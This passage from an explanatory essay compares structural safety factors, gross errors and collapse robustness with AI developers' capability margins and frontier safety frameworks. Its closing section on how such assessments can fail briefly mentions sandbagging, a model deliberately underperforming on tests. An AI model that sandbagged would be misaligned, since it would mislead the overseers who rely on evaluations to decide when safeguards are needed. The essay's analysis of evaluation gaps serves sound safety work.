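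These death rates depend heavily on rare disasters. One collapse that killed 100 residents would have raised the Dutch figure more than thirtyfold. The rates also provide little information about risk during construction, when 38 of the 43 deaths in the newspaper's cases occurred.

The calculated figure usually covers one component in one failure mode, and reaching the limit for that mode does not necessarily make the building collapse. Engineers also calculate it on the assumption that checking, construction and maintenance will meet certain standards. Vrouwenvelder warns that engineers can forget an important load or mechanism. He considers such neglected dangers more important than completely unknown ones, which he thinks are very rare.

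Other omissions make the calculated figure too pessimistic. Terwel and colleagues point out that real structures share loads in ways the calculations ignore, and that concrete usually grows stronger with age. Some faulty structures also show warning signs. In Amsterdam, people left the buildings around the Bos en Lommer plaza after large cracks appeared in its concrete deck, and investigators then found serious flaws. Because some omissions raise the calculated rate and others lower it, it could match the observed rate even if the model were badly wrong.

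Thoft-Christensen calls the target failure probabilities in design codes "operational or notional probabilities", and most code writers do not treat them as forecasts. He says a suitable target for a new code is the average calculated failure probability of components designed to older codes, provided that even the least reliable of them performed well in service. This procedure keeps much of the strength that the older codes required, including any that compensated for errors.

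### What more strength does and does not change

A simple formula shows why errors matter so much. Let "error" mean a gross error that nobody catches before it can do harm, and let F mean failure. Then

P(F) = P(F | no error) × P(no error) + P(F | error) × P(error)

where P(F | error) is the chance of failure if the structure contains an error. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a structure without an error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a structure with one has a 1 in 100 chance, and 1 structure in 100 contains one. Then

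P(F) = 10⁻⁵ × 0.99 + 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The table gives the expected number of failures among a million such structures.

| Change | Failures without an error | Failures with an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Structures without errors become ten times safer | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Uncaught errors halve | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Structures without errors become ten times safer, and those with errors twice as safe | 1 | 50 | 51 |

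Making error-free structures ten times safer reduces the total risk of collapse by only 8 percent, while halving the number of uncaught errors reduces it by 45 percent.

Errors account for 91 percent of failures in the first row, close to the figure in the Dutch study. But if errors were ten times as common and each a tenth as dangerous, they would account for 92 percent, so researchers could not distinguish the two cases by surveying failures.

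The last row shows that a larger safety factor can help a great deal if it also protects structures that contain errors, but whether it does depends on the error. In Thoft-Christensen's example, a builder uses a weaker grade of steel, which raises the chance of failure from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 6. If the designer had made the member 10 percent stronger, the chance would have been about 1 in 8,700 with the correct steel and 1 in 16 with the weaker steel. The extra strength makes the correct member 11 times less likely to fail, and the faulty one 2.5 times less likely. If an error reduced the member to a quarter of its intended strength, it would almost certainly fail even with the extra 10 percent.

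A larger safety factor helps most with moderate errors in parts that are sized by calculation. It would have done little to strengthen the Hyatt Regency's walkway connections, because nobody had calculated their strength.

Thoft-Christensen also asks whether designers should add strength to allow for errors. In his example, the cost of a structure rises with its strength, and a failure costs 20 times as much as the structure. If fewer than 2 percent of structures contain a gross error, the strength that minimizes total cost barely changes. If 5 percent do and the errors are moderate, that strength rises markedly, but a designer who ignores errors still pays at most 15 percent more on average. He concludes that, under many conditions, engineers can choose safety factors separately from their spending on error control, and he favours devoting relatively more resources to control, inspection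 and checking. Thorburn and MacArthur similarly thought that adjusting split factors mainly affected economy and serviceability.

This argument is good on cost but less clearly so on safety. If two designs cost nearly the same overall and one fails less often, an owner who values lives more than the example does should choose the stronger one.

### What checking catches

Few figures show directly how many errors checking catches. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) covers 275 errors in North American concrete structures. About three quarters were discovered through damage to the structure, with 39 cases of collapse and 172 of cracking, leaking, sagging or other distress. In the Dutch confidential reports, people found about three quarters of the errors during design or construction, mostly before any damage. The difference is probably due largely to who reported the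 cases, and neither survey can include errors that nobody found.

A second check is more useful if it covers parts of the structure that the first one did not. Suppose each check finds 80 percent of the errors in the parts it covers, but the first check covers only the parts that contain three quarters of the errors. Out of 100 errors, 40 remain. A second check of the same parts leaves 28, and further checks of those parts cannot reduce the number below 25. If the second check instead covers the whole structure, only 8 remain. These figures assume that the second checker is no more likely to miss an error because the first one did. If that assumption is wrong, more errors will remain.

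Trust can also weaken a check, as when Cooper relied on Szlapka's calculations for the Quebec Bridge. In 2011 the roof of an extension to the FC Twente football stadium in the Netherlands collapsed during construction, killing two people. The same firms had successfully built an earlier extension together, and the Dutch Safety Board found that unjustified trust had led to too little coordination and control.

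A formal independent review failed to catch design errors in a concrete footbridge at Florida International University in Miami. On 15 March 2018, while still under construction, the bridge fell onto the road below and killed six people. It broke at the joint where the last two members of its truss met the deck. The NTSB found that the designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on this joint and overestimated its strength.

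Another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design independently, but its engineer did not check the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested checking both, but that the agreed fee and time did not cover them. The firm also lacked the state qualification for this kind of review. The certificate of independent review did not show that the review had left out the joint where the bridge later broke.

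Large cracks then appeared at the joint, and engineers met to discuss them on the morning of the collapse. FIGG said the cracks were not a safety concern, and the road stayed open. Because the designers had calculated the joint's strength, a large enough safety factor could have covered their mistake. A reviewer who repeated the calculation could also have caught it.

Changes and repairs also need their own checks. In Maastricht, builders made the lowest slab in a stack of balconies thinner to save money, which left a concrete ridge under a column without proper support. They noticed cracks and added a steel bracket, but in 2003 the ridge broke and five balconies fell, killing two people. A criminal court fined the engineer of record €22,500 because nobody had adequately checked the details of the ridge or investigated the cracks further.

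### Whether reliability models can include error

Engineers disagree about how far they can use the error formula for real calculations. Robert Melchers and Mark Stewart broke design into small tasks and studied how often people make mistakes in them. According to Ren, common mistakes included misreading a code, taking the wrong value from a table and miscalculating. Engineers can model such error rates together with the usual variation in loads and materials to estimate how often a faulty design would fail, which lets them compare different kinds of checks before paying for them.

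Ren extends the approach to working conditions and organisation. Experts estimated how strongly these affect the chance of an error, and calibration questions tested how good their judgments were. Ren then simulated the effect on the reliability of a simple floor slab. The method makes its assumptions visible, but its results still depend on the experts' judgments.

Bruce Ellingwood, who helped develop the probability basis of American design standards, accepted that engineers could analyse errors in this way, but argued that they should control them through quality assurance rather than larger safety factors. David Blockley, a British engineer, was more doubtful. He held that a calculated probability is only as good as the model behind it, and that failures often arise from a project's people and organisation. He proposed using structured judgments to assess how prone a project was to an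 accident.

Work on combining human and structural reliability analysis has progressed slowly. Vrouwenvelder wrote in 2014 that a meaningful link between the two was "still far away". Terwel and colleagues called for more research but thought that, with the knowledge then available, combining them did not give satisfactory results.

Both sides are partly right, because they want to use the models for different purposes. Measured error rates can show whether a second check of a familiar task is worth its cost, even if the rates are only approximate. They are much less useful for estimating the total chance of collapse, because the model includes only the tasks that somebody listed. A simulation of the Hyatt Regency's design could have included mistakes in calculating the connection's strength only if the modellers had realised that the connection needed a calculation.

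## What protects a structure when the failure was not foreseen

A safety factor can protect a structure against a failure nobody foresaw, although it did not at the Hyatt Regency or Tacoma Narrows. A supplier fraudulently delivered substandard wire for the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge in New York, but the cables had so much spare strength that they held.

### Bad wire in the Brooklyn Bridge

The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 and hangs from four steel-wire cables. Its chief engineer, Washington Roebling, gave the cables a safety factor of six, but the anchorages, the masonry blocks that hold down the cable ends, had only about 2½. He explained the difference in a January 1877 report. The cables needed a reserve to keep the wire within its elastic limit, and in case the wire decayed, the manufacture was imperfect or the load grew beyond the original plan, as he said it almost always did.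 In the anchorages, he wrote, he had to deal only with "granite and gravity".

The bridge's trustees had just awarded the wire contract to J. Lloyd Haigh of Brooklyn, although Roebling had advised them in writing to investigate him. Roebling told his inspectors to check every coil at Haigh's factory. *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016) describes how Haigh evaded these checks. Sometimes he swapped accepted wire for rejected wire overnight, delivered the bad wire and submitted the good wire for testing again. At other times, wagons carrying approved wire stopped on the way to the bridge to exchange their loads. The inspectors eventually noticed that the pile of rejected wire never grew.

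Roebling reported the fraud in July 1878. The trustees kept it secret and kept Haigh as the supplier. Roebling estimated that the cables already contained up to 221 tons of rejected wire, which nobody could remove, and that their safety factor had fallen from six to five. He made Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge.

The cables needed 3,400 tons of wire, so the bad wire made up at most 6.5 percent. If it had no strength and was spread evenly, the safety factor would have fallen only to about 5.6. But according to *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment* (Sayenga, 2018), nobody knows which cables contain it. If two cables contained all of it, their factor would be about 5.2, and if one did, about 4.4. Roebling's estimate of five was therefore reasonably cautious. The encyclopaedia article *Brooklyn Bridge* gives the revised factor as four, which would require more bad wire than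 he estimated.

The Brooklyn Bridge was safe almost entirely because of the surplus strength in its original design. The Daily Beast's *Corruption Was Built Into the Brooklyn Bridge* gives part of the credit to the extra wires Roebling added, but each cable already had 5,282 wires, so another 150 added less than 3 percent and raised the safety factor from five to only about 5.1.

Roebling considered the bridge perfectly safe "provided nothing further takes place". The bad wire is still in the cables, and a tight outer wrapping hides almost all of their interior. Sayenga points out that inspectors cannot see whether the wires' zinc coating has worn away or cracks have started at the grooves that builders cut to join the wires. But the bridge no longer carries heavy trains. Its present safety factor could be well above or below five.

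### When surplus strength helps

The Brooklyn cables survived because the bad wire weakened them in a way that Roebling had calculated, by reducing the pull they could withstand. A simple formula extends this to other faults. Suppose a designer provides a surplus by multiplying some property of a part, such as its thickness, by m. Let r be the ratio of strength to load that the fault would have left without the surplus. If strength in the affected failure mode grows as the power a of the enlarged property, then

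true ratio = r × mᵃ

and the structure stands if this is greater than 1.

| What the designer enlarges | What goes wrong | a |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wires in a cable | Some wires are weak | 1 |
| Thickness of a plate | The plate buckles in an unchecked mode | 3 |
| Thickness of a ship's deck | A crack runs through brittle steel | 1, if the steel stays as tough |
| Strength of a bridge deck's steel | The deck flutters | 0 |
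| Floor beams of a walkway | The connections holding it up are weak | slightly below 0 |

The Brooklyn Bridge's cables were designed to hold six times their expected load, and the actual load was no greater than expected. Roebling estimated that the wire supplier's fraud left the cables with five sixths of their intended strength, so they could still hold five times the load. If they had been designed with no surplus strength, they would have broken under the expected load.

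Suppose a fault leaves half the required strength, so r is 0.5, and the designer chose a factor of 3. If a is 1, the true ratio is 1.5 and the structure stands. If a is 0, the ratio stays at 0.5, even with a factor of 30. If a is negative, more surplus makes collapse more likely. This was the case for the Hyatt Regency connections, because heavier beams would have added to their load.

A safety factor helps against an unforeseen fault only if the fault acts through something the designer enlarged and its effect is smaller than the surplus. Many human errors meet both conditions, but an unknown failure mechanism does so only by luck, because a designer cannot calculate a margin for a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

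### Safety factors and probabilities

An engineer who knew the probability of every fault would not need a rough margin of extra strength. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor altogether. One advantage is that engineers can use probabilities to distinguish a structure with spare load paths from one without, even if every part of both has the same safety factor.

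Doorn and Hansson think engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure would help. But they argue that in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. They would keep safety factors for the dangers that probabilistic analysis cannot handle.

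Hansson defends a similar position with a thought experiment based on the *Titanic*. The ship had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Suppose a shipbuilder designs a ship that is extremely unlikely to sink, according to a careful analysis. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson says a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis could be wrong.

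Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance of sinking is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, so the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $1 million.

A supporter of probabilistic design could reply that this calculation simply uses a better probability. Vrouwenvelder accepts that Bayesian methods, which treat doubt about a model as one more probability, should in principle cover every uncertainty, but adds that practice still relies on other safety concepts too. Nobody can measure the chance of a serious mistake in a new design, so the decision to provide lifeboats depends on a guess. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, for example, lifeboats would cost about $100 million per life saved.

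Hansson's argument supports safety barriers more strongly than it supports larger safety factors. A safety barrier is a separate layer of protection that should still work if the others fail. His argument is convincing about lifeboats, which he classes as a barrier, because a lifeboat can save people whatever sank the ship, while a thicker hull protects against only some causes of sinking. His other example is Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, which would put the waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper failed for some unknown reason, the clay and the rock could still hold the waste.

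Another objection is that engineers base the size of a factor mostly on structures that have already stood, so it covers the kinds of surprise those structures met. Roebling allowed for poor wire and growing loads because bridge builders knew about both. Codes matched to the reliability of older structures allow for the errors that were common in them. But if none of the older structures was light enough to flutter, engineers can't learn from their record how much surplus a structure needs to withstand flutter.

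The surplus is still useful, because strength added for familiar reasons sometimes covers a new fault. But this objection means that a factor's good record in familiar structures is weak evidence about a new type. Engineers therefore also use measures that do not depend on knowing what will go wrong.

### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in east London, built from large precast concrete panels. It had no separate frame, so the wall panels held up the floors and the walls above. At about 5.45 a.m. on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor struck a match and ignited gas leaking from a faulty nut behind the cooker.

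Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968) reports that the explosion blew out an outer wall that supported the corner of the floor above. That floor fell, followed by the walls and floors higher up, and the falling concrete broke each floor below in turn, down to the base of the tower. Most accounts give four deaths, but Inside Housing's *The LPS files* gives five.

A public inquiry led by the lawyer Hugh Griffiths called this "progressive collapse", meaning that one failure causes the next. The housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, told Parliament that November that the inquiry blamed the design, not the workmanship (Hansard, 1968). Nothing tied the panels together strongly enough to hold up the corner once a wall was missing. The inquiry found a "blind spot" among many who built this way, and thought the designers had wrongly believed that any building that met the regulations was safe.

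UNC Charlotte reports that fire or strong wind, as well as gas, could have started a progressive collapse. The designers had allowed for winds of 63 miles per hour, but winds of 105 miles per hour could be expected at a height of 200 feet about once every 60 years, and would have pushed about 2.8 times as hard. Banning gas would have left the building just as vulnerable to fire and wind.

Engineers call a structure robust if it can suffer local damage, whatever the cause, without disproportionate collapse. British regulations adopted this idea after Ronan Point and now require, according to the reference site Designing Buildings, that an accident not make a building collapse "to an extent disproportionate to the cause". Older buildings have been slower to change, and Inside Housing reports that an estimated 350 large-panel blocks in England and 59 in Scotland still have mains gas.

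### Four ways to limit a collapse

Designers can provide alternate load paths, so that if one part is lost, other parts can carry its load to the ground. The inquiry recommended arranging the walls of panel buildings this way. For example, a wall at right angles to a missing one might hold up the edge of the floor.

They can also add ties, which are continuous steel bars or strong connections running across floors and up through columns and walls. If a column disappears, the beams on either side of it can sag together like a cable and hang from the columns beyond. For a cable of length L that carries a load w on each metre and sags by s in the middle, the horizontal pull is

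H = wL²/8s

With two 6-metre beams, a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre and a sag of 0.6 metres, the pull is 600 kilonewtons. Four 20-millimetre steel bars with a yield strength of 500 N/mm² could resist that without yielding. Halving the sag would double the pull, so it helps if the beams can sag far.

This is why ductility, the ability to stretch or bend a long way without breaking, matters. To sag by 0.6 metres, the beams in this example have to lengthen by about 0.7 percent. The steel starts to yield at about 0.25 percent, so the bars have to stretch permanently while still carrying tension. In a real building, most of the stretching happens in a few places near the joints, which makes the steel more likely to break.

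If no other path can carry a part's load, designers can strengthen that part as a key element. Designing Buildings reports that British rules required new buildings taller than five storeys to resist an explosive pressure of 34 kilopascals, or about 3.5 tonnes per square metre. For existing buildings without gas, half that pressure was enough. The required pressure is based on gas explosions, so this protection still depends partly on the cause. A key element might also resist a moderate collision, but it could still rust or burn.

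The European standard on accidental loads, part 1-7 of Eurocode 1, uses all four measures. Its 2006 edition separates identifiable causes of damage, such as a truck hitting a column, from unspecified causes. For unspecified causes, its recommended rules become stricter as the consequences of collapse increase. Blocks of flats with up to four storeys need horizontal ties or floors anchored firmly to the walls. Those with five to fifteen storeys also need vertical ties, unless the designer shows that the building could survive the loss of any one supporting member. Taller blocks need a systematic risk assessment of both foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards, but the standard cannot provide a method for finding the unforeseeable ones.

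### Removing one member at a time

The member-removal check tests whether a structure has enough alternate load paths. It does not ask why a member would fail. The engineer works through these steps:

1. Delete one column, length of wall or other supporting member from a computer model of the structure.
2. Apply the loads of an ordinary day, since an accident is unlikely to coincide with the heaviest crowd or storm.
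3. Increase the loads around the gap to allow for the jolt of a sudden failure.
4. Calculate the forces on the remaining members and their connections, including the effects of steel that has yielded.
5. Delete anything that would break, and repeat the calculation until the collapse stops or goes beyond the permitted limit.
6. Put everything back and start again with the next member.

The European standard recommends limiting collapse to 15 percent of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two neighbouring storeys. If removing a member in the analysis would cause a larger collapse, the designer has to add another load path or design that member as a key element.

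The allowance for the jolt comes from an energy calculation. Suppose a weight P suddenly loses its support and a springy structure of stiffness k must carry it instead. After dropping a distance x, the weight has lost potential energy Px, and the structure has stored ½kx². The weight stops when these are equal, at x = 2P/k. This is twice the sag the same weight would cause if lowered gently, so the greatest force is also twice as large. Friction makes the real force somewhat smaller.

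Reyes-Suárez, Buitrago and colleagues in Spain did this check on a physical model as well as a computer. For *Latent resistance mechanisms of steel truss bridges after critical failures* (2025), they built one span of a railway bridge at 1/3.5 scale. They cut through members in nine different ways, loading the damaged model each time and welding the cut members back together before the next test. The load represented the heaviest ordinary trains, multiplied by 1.9 to allow for the jolt. None of the cuts made the model collapse or even bend permanently under this load.

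The team then ran 222 simulations of the bridge with main members removed, using a computer model they had checked against the tests. Load could reach the supports by several routes. When a diagonal or an upright failed, the parts around the gap bent and carried load past it. When a chord failed, the whole bridge twisted and passed much of the load to the truss on the other side. Designers normally ignore both effects when they calculate the strength of an undamaged bridge.

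For the last physical test, Reyes-Suárez and colleagues cut a main diagonal and increased the load until the model collapsed. Further simulations covered ten cases in all. The damaged bridge could carry between 1.8 and 3.0 times the ordinary test load, depending on which member had failed. Losing a lower chord reduced its strength the most, but the bridge then sagged a long way before collapsing. Losing an upper chord or an upright made the final collapse more sudden.

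These results suggest that some old truss bridges have much more reserve than their design calculations show. But the model had fully welded joints at least as strong as the members they connected. The researchers argue that riveted joints on real bridges are usually strong and rigid too. That is often true, but the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, a steel truss, fell because its joints were too weak. The tests also left every other member in good condition and used steel that stretches before it breaks, so they do not show how a rusted or brittle bridge would behave.

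### When strong connections spread a collapse

Ties and strong joints help a structure carry the load of a failed part, but they can also pull down parts that would otherwise have stood. For example, suppose each column in a long row carries a load of 1 and can carry 2. If some adjacent columns fail and the connections hold, the columns on either side of the gap share the lost load.

| Neighbouring columns lost | Load on each column beside the gap |
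|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 |

The row easily survives the loss of one column, and it survives the loss of two with no spare capacity. If three fail, the two columns beside the gap also fail, and the collapse spreads to both ends of the row.

Now suppose each connection breaks at a force of 0.8. After one column fails, each connection beside the gap has to carry only 0.5, so it holds. After three fail, each would have to carry 1.5, so it breaks. The damaged section falls, but the columns beside it never carry more than 1.8 and stay up. Like an electrical fuse, the connection has to withstand the force that follows a small failure but break before the force is large enough to pull down the neighbouring column, which here means a strength between 0.5 and 1. The drawback is that when two columns fail, these connections break and let the section fall, while strong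 connections would just have saved it.

Researchers at the same university in Valencia tested this idea on a full-sized building in June 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. ICITECH's *Buildings that include weak points on purpose withstand more damage*, an account from the researchers' own institute, compares the method to a lizard shedding its tail. According to Archinect's *Lizard tails are effective at producing building collapse prevention strategies*, the building measured 15 by 12 metres and had two storeys of precast concrete. Its connections held the structure together in normal use and were designed to separate before a large collapse could spread. The researchers caused a large initial failure, and the collapse stayed in one part of the building.

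ICITECH says that the usual strong connections work well after small failures but can make large ones worse. Its examples of complete or very large collapses are the Champlain Towers in Florida, a building in Peñíscola, Spain, in 2021 and one in Abadan, Iran, in 2022. It expects the new method to add little or nothing to construction costs, but designing the connections takes more work. In ZME Science's *How a lizard tail inspired a new building system that sheds parts*, Jose Adam, one of the researchers, says that engineers have to consider many possible failures, using detailed simulations that are not common in practice. His team is working on simpler procedures.

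One successful test shows that the method can work in a low concrete building. A tower is harder to protect, because connections that separate can stop a collapse from spreading sideways but cannot keep falling floors from landing on the ones below. At Ronan Point, one corner fell almost all the way down while the rest of the tower stood. The weak joints did not hold the corner up, but they may have kept it from pulling down the parts of the building next to it.

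### Failures that these measures miss

A member-removal check would not have revealed the danger at Tacoma Narrows, where the deck began to twist while its girders were still whole. In that check, engineers remove one part on paper and see whether the remaining parts are overloaded. They do not calculate whether moving air will feed energy into the structure. Adding ties or spare columns would not have shown whether it would, either.

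The check also fails when members share corrosion. The engineer deletes one member and assumes the others have their full strength, but the corrosion that broke the first has often weakened its neighbours too. In the row of columns above, losing one raises the load on each column beside the gap to 1.5. If rust has taken 30 percent of every column's strength, those neighbours can carry only 1.4, and the whole row falls. The stays of the Morandi Bridge and the tendons of the Carola Bridge had the same weakness.

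A design error that affects every similar part has the same effect. None of the Hyatt Regency's fourth-floor connections could have carried the load of another. A removal check might still have prevented that collapse, because an engineer who deleted one hanger rod would have had to ask how much the other connections could hold. But many computer models assume that connections are strong enough, and such a model would have wrongly shown the walkway to be safe.

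Getting people off the structure is the closest equivalent of a lifeboat. It works whether the cause is flutter, corrosion or a design error, as long as there is enough time. There was enough time at Tacoma Narrows but not at the Silver Bridge. There was also enough time at Quebec, but nobody ordered the workers off.

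## What a margin below an AI capability threshold measures

An AI developer that keeps a margin below a dangerous level of capability is trying to do what a bridge designer does with a safety factor. The developer estimates how far a model is from the level that would require stronger safeguards, and aims to have those safeguards ready before the model reaches it. The estimate covers only the dangers the developer chose to test for, and it has no agreed unit.

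### From a harm to a test result

An assessment starts with a harm pathway, a sequence of steps by which an AI system could lead to a particular harm. For a biological attack, someone would have to obtain a dangerous organism, grow enough of it and release it, and most people would fail at one of these steps. The developer looks for the steps where a model's help would matter most, then picks an ability to use as a proxy for the danger, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Testers measure that ability and compare the result with a capability threshold, a level at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are necessary.

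A threat model lists the actors, capabilities and harm pathways that an assessment sets out to examine. It serves the same purpose as a bridge designer's list of failure modes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what the company had to show before treating a model as safely below a threshold. Anthropic had to argue that it had mapped the most likely and serious threat models and left out none that carried substantial risk. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. Researchers also had to try to draw out those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse. They then had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full assessment. If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

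### Allowances for weak tests and for growth

A capability margin has to cover both abilities that the tests missed and growth before the next assessment. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, addressed both with numbers. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level that worried it, and planned to repeat them each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the training computation, its effective compute is ten times greater.

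The policy also called for a sixfold buffer. A model that fell just short of the trigger could grow fourfold before anyone tested it again, which left a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, to cover whatever the tests had missed.

Anthropic could not measure this buffer reliably. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the factor of 6, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the figure in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval but began allowing six months of improvements made after training, rather than three, before a full assessment. The shorter limit had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

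In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and replaced the fourfold interval with regular reporting. The version that took effect in July (2026) contains no numerical margin. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For some models that it uses only internally, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of deciding that they pose significantly greater risks.

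Each Risk Report describes the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If two reports are six months apart, the first could be seven months out of date when the second appears. The separate analyses shorten this gap, but only if somebody judges that a model has become significantly more capable or risky.

OpenAI also uses thresholds described in words. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new abilities could create risks of severe harm, one of them biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented ones.

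In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. In both documents, OpenAI expressed doubt about which side of the threshold Astra was on but did not say how far the model was from it.

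According to Anthropic (2026), Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first. Companies began adopting such frameworks voluntarily, but the frameworks now have some legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

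### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a model's measured ability is C and the threshold is m times as high, so the margin is m. If the ability of the developer's best model doubles every T months, then after t months it is

C × 2^(t/T)

It reaches the threshold when 2^(t/T) = m, which gives

t = T × log₂ m

An example in a footnote to Anthropic's current policy provides an estimate of T. In the example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. That is a doubling time of 12 / log₂ 9, or about 3.8 months. The table rounds this to 4 months and also uses 2 and 8 months.

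| Margin | Months it lasts if T = 2 | If T = 4 | If T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 20.7 |

If T is 4 months, a margin of 2 lasts four months and a margin of 6 lasts about ten. Tripling the margin adds only about six months because growth uses up each factor of two in the same four months.

The formula also gives the margin needed for a given reporting interval. Over seven months, ability would grow by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. A margin of 6 would then leave a factor of about 1.8 to cover weaknesses in the tests, while a margin of 3 would run out before the next report.

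These figures are rough. Anthropic chose the ninefold growth to illustrate a definition, not as a measurement. Effective compute describes a model at the end of its main training. Anthropic had no metric for later improvements, such as better prompting or software that lets a model use tools, so it counted them in calendar months. Growth also comes in steps, because developers train models in discrete sizes. If a model is a factor of 3 below the threshold and its successor is four times as capable, the successor crosses the threshold as soon as it is finished, regardless of the average monthly growth in the formula.

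T can shrink too. A model could cross Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research by helping to double the overall rate of progress. In the footnote's example, effective compute would then grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold, and T would fall to about 1.9 months. A margin of 6 would last about five months instead of the expected ten.

### Three errors in the assessment

A structural calculation can miss a failure because the assumed load is wrong, the strength rule does not hold, or the analysis omits the failure mode. AI assessments can go wrong in corresponding ways.

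| Structure | AI model |
|---|---|
| The load is higher than expected | The model is more capable than the tests showed, or becomes so sooner than forecast |
| The strength rule does not hold | The danger begins at a lower level of the tested ability than the threshold assumes |
| The analysis omits the failure mode | The threat model omits the harm pathway, or nobody tested the capability |

Underestimating an AI model's ability is the closest match to underestimating the load on a structure. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. In 2025, OpenAI was still working on threat models and tests for several problems, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

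*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that stops holding. A developer might test what a model knows, assuming that it can help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training. But models can now take in very long documents, so a user could supply the missing knowledge. The test would still measure the model's knowledge accurately, but it would no longer show how much the model could help.

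A margin can absorb errors of both kinds, just as a safety factor can:

true margin = m × (measured ability / actual ability) × (actual danger level / assumed danger level)

Suppose the recorded margin is 6, but the tests find only half of the model's ability and the danger begins at half the assumed level. The true margin is then 6 × ½ × ½, or 1.5. If the doubling time T is 4 months, the margin lasts 2.3 months instead of 10.3, because each factor-of-two error shortens it by one doubling time. The undersized plates of the I-35W bridge held for 40 years because the load on them grew slowly, but an AI developer would have much less time to discover a similar mistake.

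If the threat model omits a pathway, the formula does not include that pathway's margin. As with a forgotten failure mode, the omission can only make the AI model look safer than it is. A developer who widens the margin on the listed pathways from 2 to 6 may delay the model's release, and with it any harm through the omitted pathway, but would still not know that the danger existed.

New combinations of tools can have the same effect. Suppose an attack requires two skills. A model has one of them and is a factor of 6 short of the other, so the developer tests only the missing skill. Then somebody releases a specialised program that supplies it. The model has not changed and its test result is still correct, but anyone who uses the model and the program together can carry out the attack. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*,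 warn that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities can miss such combinations with smaller, specialised AI tools, and recommend evaluating how capabilities and models interact.

Anthropic tried to close this gap in its 2025 policy by requiring a compelling case that no unexamined threat model carried substantial risk. Like the European rule on unforeseeable hazards in tall buildings, the requirement is sensible but includes no method for showing that the list of threat models is complete. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve developers with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most of the frameworks scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The study measured written commitments, so some developers may do more than they promise. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

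### A ratio without a unit

The strength of a steel rod and the load on it are both forces, measured in the same unit. The comparison between structures and AI capability fails because there is no such unit for the ability to help a beginner make a weapon.

Different scales can therefore give different margins for the same model. Suppose one developer measures a margin of 4 in effective compute, which doubles every 4 months. Another uses a scale on which ability grows with the square root of effective compute, so it measures a margin of 2 and ability doubles every 8 months. On either scale, the model would reach the threshold in 8 months. A reader learns very little from a factor alone and more from an estimate in months, provided that growth stays steady. For many tests, even a factor is not meaningful, because a score of 80 percent does not represent twice the ability of a score of 40 percent,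 and scores cannot keep doubling past 100 percent.

Engineers also have equations that predict when a beam will yield, and they can break a sample to check. AI developers have no equation for calculating the chance of harm from test results, and they set their thresholds by judgment. Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model meets that description.

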